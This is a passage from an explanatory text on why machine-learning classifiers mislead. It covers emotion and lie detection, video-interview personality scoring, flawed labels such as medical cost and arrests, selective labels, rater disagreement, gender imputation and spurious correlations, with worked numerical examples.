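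Averaging explains how both findings can be true. Suppose a tenth of the variance in viewers' facial reactions comes from how amusing the video is, and the rest comes from differences between viewers. One viewer's reaction then correlates with how amusing the video is at only 0.32 (√0.1). The average reaction of 20 viewers correlates at 0.83, because their individual differences mostly cancel out. A film studio could therefore use such a program to compare two trailers, but an employer would learn little from using it on one applicant.

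Developers often add other signals, such as voice or pulse, to improve their predictions. Several weak signals can predict better than one if their errors differ, but none of the added signals is reliable by itself. Barrett and colleagues report that skin conductance, which increases with sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and *Darwin Was Wrong* describes similar variation in the voice and in brain activity.

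Context helps people read faces, and those who rated the actors' photographs judged them differently once they knew the scenario. Context may also help programs, but it makes them harder to test. If a program's input includes the fact that an applicant has just been insulted, it can output "angry" without using the face, and it will do the same for everyone who is insulted. A fair test would compare the program with a version that receives the context but not the face.

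### Lies told on request

Lie detection requires a longer chain of inference than emotion detection, because it usually assumes that lying causes fear or mental strain and that this shows. But honest people under suspicion get nervous too, which *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* (2026) mentions as a standard criticism of lie-detector tests that measure bodily reactions. People who judge by watching and listening are right roughly 54% of the time, little better than chance.

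Some published programs seem to do far better. Andrews and colleagues describe a study by Tsuchiya and colleagues, who wanted to detect lies in remote job interviews. They asked four participants to describe images falsely, recorded their faces, eye movements and pulse, and reported high accuracy. With so few people, a program could succeed by learning their individual habits. Describing a picture falsely on request is also very different from hiding from an employer that you were once fired.

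Larger collections have similar faults. In *Experimental economics for machine learning*, Bershadskyy, Dinges and colleagues (2024) checked six collections commonly used to train lie detectors against three requirements: a known truth, speakers who could gain from the lie itself, and experimenters who did not deceive participants. None met all three. In one, 80 people followed instructions to describe someone they liked as if they disliked them, and the reverse. Another has 121 clips from real trials, labelled as truth or lies according to the outcome of the case. A third comes from a game on an American talk show, in which 862 of 1,049 statements were lies, so a program that always answered "lie" would be right 82% of the time. The largest collection from outside a laboratory, which accompanies *DecepGPT* (2026), has 1,695 samples and also comes from a television game.

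Bershadskyy and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people chose for themselves whether to lie. Each student rolled a die in front of one camera and reported the number over video chat to an experimenter who couldn't see the die. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many euros, and a 6 earned nothing. A colleague later checked the recordings. Of the 96 students with usable recordings, 37.5% lied. Programs trained on the videos reached 67% accuracy, only slightly better than the 62.5% they would have reached by calling everyone honest. The most informative signal was head position in the trial clips but emotional expression in the dice game, which suggests that there is no general sign of lying for a program to learn.

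External testing is therefore especially important here. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, report a contest designed as an external test. Eighteen teams trained systems on four collections and had to detect lies in material from elsewhere. The winner reached 71.35% accuracy with a system that turned facial movements into written descriptions and had a language model analyse them for signs such as mental strain. The next two teams reached about 57% but caught few of the lies. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of lies caught with the share of lie verdicts that were correct, were 7.69 and 11.31 out of 100. Together with the accuracy figures, these scores imply that the lies they correctly identified made up only about 2% and 3% of all clips. Both teams' systems probably labelled almost every clip truthful, which would have been right a little over half the time in this test.

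The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, a commentary from December 2026, concludes that AI is no better than people at spotting liars. This is fair for the runners-up but may be too harsh on the winner, although nobody reported how well people would do on the same clips. *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* (2026) reports that the verbal signs of lying also carry over inconsistently from one collection to another, so switching from faces to words doesn't remove the problem.

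Governments have sometimes funded these methods without waiting for such evidence. The Skeptic reports that the American airport security agency spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013 on training staff to spot terrorists by 94 signs, including fleeting facial expressions, without first showing that the method worked. The European Union put €4.5 million into iBorderCtrl, which Meyer (2018), in *AI Lie Detector?*, describes as a pilot scheme for Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard on their own computers while a program looked for signs of lying. Border staff would then carry out closer checks on anyone it flagged. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) reports that the system wrongly flagged a reporter who tried it as a liar.

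One false alarm doesn't establish an error rate, but even a fairly good detector would produce many false alarms at a border. Suppose one traveller in 100 lies, and a system matches the contest winner by correctly classifying 71% of liars and 71% of honest people. Among 10,000 travellers, it would flag 71 liars and 2,871 honest people.

### Scoring job applicants

Vendors of hiring tools claim that a recording can predict how someone will work. Retorio, a Munich company, sells software that derives Big Five personality scores from video interviews. Journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster tested it by changing performers' appearance or surroundings. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, one woman scored as less conscientious with glasses on and as much less neurotic in a headscarf. Another woman scored as less agreeable and more neurotic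 when her video was darkened. A man scored as much more conscientious with a bookshelf or a picture on the wall behind him. Changes to the sound had little effect on anyone's scores.

The broadcaster tested only a few people, so its results can't show how often such changes would alter a hiring decision. But they do show that the background can affect the score, as the blue wall did in the invented example. Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. That is true, but it suggests that the software measures the impression a person makes. In a text for clients to send to their staff, Retorio describes the tool as a way to see applicants through the eyes of several thousand recruiters. A bookshelf may well impress a recruiter even if the applicant isn't conscientious.

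Software that predicts personality from text can be just as erratic. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, which score applicants from résumés and social media profiles. Using material from 94 technical graduate students, it checked whether the tools ranked them in the same order after a change that shouldn't matter. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations among the traits each tool scores, where 1 means an identical order.

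| Change | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Different file format for the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |

Rhea and colleagues take 0.90 as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the desirable standard. Some of the Humantic AI figures call for caution because the last row covers only the 27 people whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn, and the researchers added the LinkedIn addresses about four months after the first scoring. But they scored each person's résumé and LinkedIn profile in Crystal on the same day, so the passage of time can't explain Crystal's low correlations.

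The same paper reports that when Hilke Schellmann, one of its authors, tested an automated phone interview for applicants, the software gave her a score for competence in English even though she had spoken only German or Chinese.

### Withdrawals by vendors

Some companies have dropped such features voluntarily. HireVue, a large American video-interview company, said in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces because this added little to what it could predict from their words. Microsoft's emotion software once came with the claim, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, that emotions are "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022 Microsoft said it would retire the feature, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are.

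These decisions are evidence against the features, since companies rarely give up a product that works and sells. But they do little to protect applicants. HireVue kept scoring what applicants said, which needs separate evidence that it works, and a customer who wants facial analysis can look for another supplier. The European Union has since banned most emotion inference at work and in schools.

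### A reliability check

A buyer can find many of these faults without seeing how the software works. Rhea and colleagues did their audit from outside, using ordinary subscriptions that cost about $3,000. A test is reliable if its score stays the same when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Checking reliability takes three steps.

1. **Score the same person twice.** Submit the same recording again, then have the person repeat the interview within a few days. A much longer gap would allow for real change.
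2. **Change only what should not matter.** Alter the background, lighting, glasses or file format, one at a time. Write the list beforehand, so that the vendor can't decide afterwards that bookshelves are relevant.
3. **Compare the shift with the gap between accepted and rejected candidates.** A shift of six points matters little if the groups are 50 points apart and a great deal if they are 12 apart.

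In an invented example, an employer accepts candidates who score at least 60. Accepted candidates have averaged 66 and rejected ones 54, a gap of 12 points. Five volunteers each submit the same recording twice, then a version with a bookshelf edited into the background.

| Volunteer | First score | Same recording again | With bookshelf | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 53 | 61 | Changes to accept |
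| B | 57 | 57 | 64 | Changes to accept |
| C | 61 | 60 | 55 | Changes to reject |
| D | 66 | 66 | 72 | Accept both times |
| E | 70 | 71 | 68 | Accept both times |

Resubmitting the recording changes the scores by an average of 0.6 points, which looks excellent. The bookshelf changes them by an average of 6 points, half the gap between accepted and rejected candidates, and reverses three of the five decisions. The employer has to ignore plus and minus signs when averaging, because otherwise the rises and falls partly cancel and the average shift appears to be only 2.8 points. The same thing happened with Crystal, where changing the file format roughly doubled some people's scores for "steadiness" and halved others', while the typical score barely changed. A real check needs far more than five people and should include the groups who will apply.

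A score that fails this check can't be a good measure of the trait. If a man is scored 55 for conscientiousness in front of a wall and 64 in front of a bookshelf, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and the employer can't tell which. Unreliability also limits how well a score can predict anything else, including job performance. If the score's errors are random, its correlation with another measure can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two scorings of the same people. If two scorings correlate at 0.36, for example, the score's correlation with job performance can be at most 0.6, and it may be zero.

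Passing the check is only a minimum, because a score can be consistently wrong. A program that rated honesty by the number of letters in a person's surname would give that person the same score in any lighting. Crystal gave identical results when Rhea and colleagues resubmitted the same résumés a month later. Someone still has to compare those results, like the MBA graduates' stable face scores, with the trait itself or with people's later job performance.

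## Checking what the label records

Some traits do show in the data. A doctor can learn a lot about how ill someone is from their medical records, and so can a classifier. But the classifier learns to predict whatever its makers used as the label, which may be a poor record of the trait.

Call the construct Y*, the recorded label Y and the inputs X. With enough examples, a classifier trained to keep its squared errors small will predict the average label among people with the same inputs, written E[Y | X]. If Y and Y* are on the same scale, its average squared error against the construct is

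E[(E[Y | X] − Y*)²] = E[Var(Y* | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − E[Y* | X])²]

The first term on the right is how much the construct varies among people with identical inputs. The second is the squared gap between the average label and the average construct for those people. Neither term depends on the number of training examples. More data and a better fit bring the predictions closer to the average label but do not change the gap between the average label and the average construct.

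Such a gap comes from mistakes that follow a pattern, so that people with the same need receive different labels. Random mistakes don't create it. If clerks mistype some labels, but err too high as often as too low for every kind of person, the errors cancel out in the average.

Suppose a care programme uses yearly medical cost as its label for need. Care costs 1,000 per unit of need in group A but 700 in group B, whose members find it harder to see a doctor. The classifier predicts cost perfectly, and the programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is at least 7,000.

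| Need | Cost in group A | Cost in group B | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6,000 | 4,200 | Neither |
| 7 | 7,000 | 4,900 | A only |
| 9 | 9,000 | 6,300 | A only |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,000 | Both |

A patient in group A qualifies with a need of 7, while one in group B has to reach 10. Checking the predictions against the label would reveal no error, because everyone with a predicted cost of 7,000 does cost 7,000.

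### The health-cost study

Something very similar happened in American hospitals, many of which run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Outsiders can rarely see more than a commercial algorithm's scores, but they also had its inputs, its label and data on the patients' later health. They studied 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each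 patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those who scored above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

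The algorithm still predicted cost well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so any accurate prediction of cost would have understated how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, jobs and child care, and to research on distrust of the health system and on doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

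To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. They used two thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Training label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
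| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Replacing cost with chronic conditions as the label nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others, so a developer who looked only at predictive performance could have defended any of the three.

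The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result shows how large the disparity was, but no retrained model achieved it.

The doctors who made the final choice corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of the patients who enrolled, close to the 18.3% that a random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share of Black patients to 29.2%.

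The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction. The inputs and training method stayed the same.

Cost was a defensible label, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction to compare the ten most widely used algorithms. But such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on ordinary appointments and home care. Even a hospital that cared only about money therefore had reason to prefer avoidable cost as the label.

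Chronic conditions are still a proxy. A condition usually enters the record only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are under the new label too. The sickest patients also may not be the ones extra nursing would help most. The hospital assumed they were, and neither label tests that assumption.

### When extra inputs do harm

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding inputs can make predictions worse when the label is flawed. Developers often include every input they have because they expect training to ignore the useless ones. This practice is sound when the label is the construct or differs from it only by random noise.

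Suppose the classifier in the invented care programme is given each patient's need but not their group. If the groups are equally large at every level of need, it will predict a cost of 850 per unit of need for everyone, which is wrong by 150 per unit for every patient. But the programme will now admit people from both groups once their need passes about 8.2, so it selects by need alone. Adding group membership, or anything else that reveals the difference between the groups, such as last year's bills, would make the cost predictions exact but bring back the unfair cut-off.

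Among people who are alike in all the other inputs, an input may be related to the label in one direction and to the construct in the other, or it may be unrelated to the construct. In either case, leaving it out gives better predictions of the construct. The proof assumes that the input enters the prediction linearly.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data, released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost. One had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, whatever the number of places in the programme, and it also selected more Black patients. So a team that can't get a better label may still be able to improve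 its classifier by removing inputs.

Their other example is crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested again. But that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offences to be arrested the same number of times where there are more police. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, using it as an input improves the prediction of arrests but worsens the prediction of crimes.

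The condition is hard to apply because a team that lacks records of the construct cannot calculate how an input relates to it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate who would reoffend among 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one American county. Whether including the neighbourhood improved or worsened the predictions depended on how they assumed it related to reoffending. A team without records of the construct has to reason from what it knows about how the records it does have were made.

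### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Tools that score defendants, such as COMPAS, are usually trained on later arrests. Critics have long objected that police arrest minorities more readily, especially for drug and traffic offences, where officers choose whom to stop. Developers and researchers have responded by using arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked whether this label is any better. They used reports of about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both listed as Black or white. The reports describe the offender whether or not an arrest followed, so the researchers could calculate how often police made an arrest.

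| Offence | Arrests of white offenders | Arrests of Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

The direction of the gap surprises people who expect arrest records always to exaggerate offending by Black people. Most of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the recorded offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the recorded offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for about half of the incidents in Tennessee with a Black offender.

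Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, and people in heavily policed Black communities may be less willing to cooperate with the police. The data can't show which explanation is right, because they don't record how much anyone cooperated.

Whatever the cause, arrests are a misleading measure of reoffending. If a man in Nashville and a man in Memphis each commit one simple assault that someone reports, at these rates the man in Nashville is about twice as likely to be labeled "reoffended". A tool trained on arrests would therefore score people like him as higher risk. It would also underestimate the danger from sex offenders, since police make an arrest in only about a quarter of reported rapes.

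The true rates are probably lower still, because these records leave out unreported crimes. No single correction would fix the label, because its error varies by offence and place and may even reverse direction between drug crimes and assaults.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Some people have no label. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a firm learns how someone works only if it hires them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), whose main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. Investigations also leave some people without labels, as in the Allegheny child-welfare records.

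*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as Y = ZY*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 for people the decision-maker selected and 0 for everyone else. Anyone with Z = 0 therefore gets a label of 0, whatever the true outcome. A common mistake is to read that 0 as "did not reoffend" when the person was in jail.

Dropping those people from the data doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may have known something that the records lack. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge notices that 40 of them have family in the courtroom and releases those 40. Four reoffend. Of the 60 whom the judge detains, 30 would have reoffended. A classifier trained on the released defendants would predict that 10% of people with this record reoffend, and a held-out test on other released defendants would show the same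 rate. If the court then releases all 100 defendants, 34 of them will reoffend.

Retraining on new data can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which a lender's model accepts only one type of person, all of whom succeed. Each time the lender retrains the model on the people it accepted, an even more confident version of the same rule fits the data better. The lender never sees how the people it rejected would have done, so it cannot get evidence against the rule.

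There are several partial remedies:

- **Report a range.** In the bail example, the court knows that 4 of the released defendants reoffended and nothing about the other 60, so the total for all 100 lies somewhere between 4 and 64. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops ranges of this kind for comparing algorithms with human decisions. Its exact answers require the assumption that, among people with the same records, selection had nothing to do with the outcome. The judge who looked round the courtroom breaks that assumption.
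- **Use differences between decision-makers.** If cases reach judges more or less at random, the lenient judges release some defendants whom the strict ones would have detained, and their outcomes fill part of the gap.
- **Ask experts about the missing outcomes.** *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment decisions left their potential for recovery unknown. It keeps the cases with a known outcome apart from those with only an expert's guess, and tests the model on each. This is sensible, because a guess about what would have happened can be wrong in its own systematic way.
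- **Select a few people at random.** A lender can grant some loans to applicants whom it would normally refuse. This gives the cleanest evidence, but it costs money, and a court can hardly do it with dangerous defendants.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data collected under the old one. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how many people in its test had known outcomes, and who chose those people.

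### Labels made by raters

Many tasks have no event to record, so developers pay people to judge examples. The labels then depend on exactly what the developers ask.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple rulebooks: a dress code, a school-meal policy, a code for dogs in a block of flats and guidelines for online comments. For each, they collected 2,000 pictures or texts and had 20 people from each of two groups judge every item. One group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. The other group did not see the rule and said only whether certain features were present, such as a high sugar content in a meal. The researchers then counted any item with a forbidden feature as a violation.

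The raters who answered the factual questions produced more violations, although the two methods should logically agree. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling these raters what the judgement was for did not remove it. People seem more cautious about finding a feature when they know that it means condemning someone, though the experiment doesn't establish why. Models trained on the factual labels were stricter than human judges in all four settings. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that developers routinely train systems this way, because factual labels are cheaper and often already available.

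The choice of raters matters as much as the question they are asked. Platforms use classifiers to find toxic comments. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) cite earlier research in which such classifiers too often flagged African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Labels can easily cause this. If raters who don't know the dialect mark a friendly greeting as offensive, the classifier learns to treat the words of the greeting as signs of abuse, and a test against the same raters' labels won't reveal the mistake.

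### What averaging hides

Developers usually combine several ratings of an item by taking the average or the majority. This works well for careless slips, which differ from rater to rater and tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding that most raters share.

Suppose 20 people rate a message in African American English. Sixteen don't speak the dialect and mark the message as offensive, and four do and see nothing wrong. If "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, the average rating is 0.8, and the majority label is "offensive". Two hundred raters from the same pool would average about 0.8 again. The majority label is the same as it would be if all 20 had found the message offensive, so someone who sees only the label can't tell that the speakers of the dialect disagreed.

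A developer who keeps the individual ratings can instead train on the share of raters who objected, which at least keeps 0.8 distinct from 1. The developer can also change how many objections it takes to label an item as a violation. If the platform required 90% agreement, it would leave this message up, but it would also leave up an insult that only its targets recognise. The right threshold therefore depends on which mistake is worse.

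For text in a dialect, it makes more sense to ask raters who speak it, or to keep a separate label for each group of raters and decide openly whose interpretation counts. A developer can also send disputed items to a better-informed panel. Balagopalan and colleagues treat an item as highly contentious if at least 20% of raters disagree with the rest. They also note that legal systems settle disagreements by explicit procedures, such as requiring a unanimous jury. Many large datasets have only a handful of ratings per item, too few to show whether a disagreement is a mistake or a real difference of opinion.

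Many researchers now replace human raters with language models, which brings a similar problem. Wang and Song tested four such models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a published set of short test sentences. It includes 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people. All four models had an overall balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, above 0.95.

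Two of them, however, missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Since only the name of the group changed, the rest of the wording can't explain the difference. In its stated reasons, Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its reasons differed in this way in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. A stated reason may not be what produced the answer, but it does show which definition the model put forward.

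Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition to the instructions, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women shrank slightly in both models, but chance could explain the change. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed more hateful sentences about immigrants once it was added. Its responses sometimes gave that omission as the reason. A clearer definition can therefore make a model worse at detecting hate against groups the definition leaves out, without reliably improving detection for the groups it includes.

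The tests used only artificial English sentences and models from Chinese developers, so the size of the gap may differ for other text or models. Still, anyone who used Hy4 or DeepSeek to label a training set, or to compare how much abuse different groups receive, would probably undercount abuse of women.

Some mismatches in the study came from different definitions of hate speech rather than mistakes by the models. All four models' answers differed from the labels on 26 sentences, and 24 of these were attacks such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels these attacks as not hateful because they don't target a protected group, while the models classified them as hate speech. A developer has to decide which definition to use before counting either answer as an error.

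### Trustworthy faces in old portraits

Raters' impressions are a reasonable label for a study of impressions, but not for a study of the people rated. In a 2020 study, Safra, Chevallier, Grèzes and Baumard trained an algorithm to imitate people's ratings of how trustworthy a face looks, then applied it to European portraits painted between 1500 and 2000. The scores rose over the centuries, which they took as a sign that people had come to trust one another more.

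Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, object that looking trustworthy differs from trusting others. A portrait sitter might smile because it was fashionable, or because they wanted to seem honest. Safra and colleagues later added a note to their online materials saying that the algorithm rates only perceived trustworthiness, but Spanton and Guest observe that the article itself draws conclusions about society.

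The scores are also a poor measure of perceived trustworthiness. On real faces, their correlation with human ratings was only 0.22, which means they explained about 5% of the variance. The training faces were computer-generated and all white. The raters were mostly modern Westerners, and people in 1600 may have judged faces differently. Few people could afford a portrait, so the paintings show mainly rich white men.

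A better version of this study could help show how wealthy Europeans liked to look in paintings. The rise in the scores may well be real, but the label supports none of the further steps needed to infer a rise in trust between people.

### Gender: individuals and groups

In many datasets, gender labels record what someone guessed from a photograph or a first name. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, cite research which found that facial-analysis systems in practice reduce gender to how a person presents. Presentation may differ from gender identity, and a system with two categories will misclassify anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

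They distinguish whether a prediction is valid, meaning that it measures something well, from whether it is legitimate, meaning that it should have any authority over the person. Critics and users of such systems often confuse the two questions. They consider a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and argue that every gender prediction does this to some degree. But some predictions can still give valid measurements of groups. They reserve the word "imputation" for predictions used only to describe or audit a system as a whole.

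A classifier can be acceptable for groups but not for individuals. Suppose a film archive lists 300 women and 700 men, and a classifier labels 95% of each group correctly. It labels 285 women and 35 men as women, so it estimates that women make up 32% of the list, when the true figure is 30%. Researchers who know the error rates can correct the estimate exactly: (0.32 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.30. But correcting the total doesn't help the 50 people whom the classifier mislabelled. Those errors matter little if the researchers publish only the total, but a great deal if a building's managers use the classifier to decide who may enter the women's changing room.

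The correction works only if the error rates come from people like those on the list. It also can't measure discrimination against trans and nonbinary people, whom the two categories leave out. Dong and Wang would therefore allow imputation only when it helps to fight discrimination and no other reasonable method would work. Since they find every gender prediction illegitimate to some degree, a builder who follows their view would avoid imputation whenever there is a reasonable alternative.

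A guessed label can be right for some questions. An employer who turns women away is reacting to a name or an appearance, so a study of those decisions needs a record of how the employer perceived each applicant. The same label would be wrong for a form that addresses people by their gender.

In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses to detect racial disparities in car loans. Dong and Wang note that an advertiser could use the same method to target individuals.

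### Choosing among candidate labels

A team should choose its label before it trains anything, and write down its reasons.

1. Describe the construct in one sentence, along with the decision it will inform. "Patients whom extra nursing would help" is a different construct from "patients who will be expensive".
2. List every available label, including those that would cost money to collect. The most convenient one often records what an organisation did about a person, such as a payment, an arrest or a dismissal.
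3. Trace how a value gets into the record. For each step, such as visiting a doctor or calling the police, ask whether two people with the same Y* would be equally likely to get through it. Ask also what else the label counts, as when a benefits agency records honest errors as fraud.
4. Count the people who have no label, and find out whose decision left them without one.
5. Measure the construct more directly in a small sample, even if doing so for everyone would be too expensive. Then compare people from different groups who have the same label or score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions.
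6. Train the same model on each candidate and compare the people it selects. If the lists are nearly the same, the choice matters little. If they differ as much as those in the hospital study, someone with responsibility for the decision should make the choice, since the accuracy figures won't make it for them.
7. If people supply the labels, ask them the question that the system will have to answer. Keep every individual rating and record who gave it.
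8. If every candidate fails, don't train the classifier. A larger collection of the same labels won't help.

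## Training: how a coincidence in the data becomes a rule

Once a team has chosen its label, it can train the classifier. The computer adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over the training examples:

L_avg = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and label of example i, and n is the number of examples. The loss ℓ grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the label. The formula doesn't depend on why an answer is right, so training can use any cue that lowers the average loss, whether it is a symptom of a disease or a mark left by the X-ray machine.

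Averaging also means that a few exceptions add little to a rule's measured error. The blue-wall rule gets only 20 of the invented firm's 200 photographs wrong, so it has a lower error rate than a sounder cue that is right three times out of four.

### When a correlation is spurious

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, an early version of the Clever Hans survey, write a spurious correlation as a pair ⟨y, a⟩. Here y is a label, such as "reliable", and a is an attribute of the input, such as a blue wall. They sort the examples into groups g = (y, a) by both. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give a condition that anyone can check by counting:

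P_train(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P_train(Y = y)

Half of the firm's employees have the label "reliable", but 90% of those in front of a blue wall do, so the blue wall and the label meet the condition.

A genuine symptom of a disease meets it too, so the condition is too broad on its own. For a correlation to be spurious in the sense used so far, it also has to change where people use the classifier:

P_use(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P_train(Y = y | A = a)

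A change in the base rate alone will shift the probability of a condition given a good symptom, so someone still has to find out why that probability changed.

Ye and colleagues also require that the attribute occur with more than one label for the correlation to count as spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a correlation can be spurious even if it is perfect in the training data. The objection is right, and the COVID-19 detectors described below are an example.

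A correlation in the data also doesn't prove that a trained model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava studied a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may contradict the other. The odds of the label "contradiction" were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared. They tested ten such cues by removing each one with small edits that kept the meaning, then checking whether the model's prediction changed. The language model BERT relied on nine of the cues, and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six, although both had learned from the same sentences.

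### The coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built an example simple enough to work out by hand. They gave one label to the digits 0 to 4 in a standard collection of handwritten digits and another to 5 to 9. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape gave the right label 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training batch and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test set.

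If the two training batches are the same size, colour is right 85% of the time in training. The two cues would then perform as follows on 400 typical images.

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both right | 255 | 30 |
| Only shape right | 45 | 270 |
| Only colour right | 85 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 90 |

Shape and colour predict different labels for 130 of the training images, and colour is correct for 85 of those. The rule with the fewest training errors therefore uses only colour. It correctly classifies 340 of the 400 training images (85%) but only 40 of the 400 test images (10%).

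The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained performed much as expected from the table. It scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, far worse than guessing. The training score is slightly above 85%, presumably because the network also memorised some individual images. A network they trained on greyscale versions of the same images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test, so a network could learn the shapes well enough without colour. But a team that compared the two networks on held-out images from the training batches would have chosen the one that used colour.

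### Easy cues and equally good fits

The model relied on colour because colour was the better predictor in training. Neural networks can also rely on a shortcut that is the worse predictor, if it is easier to learn. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

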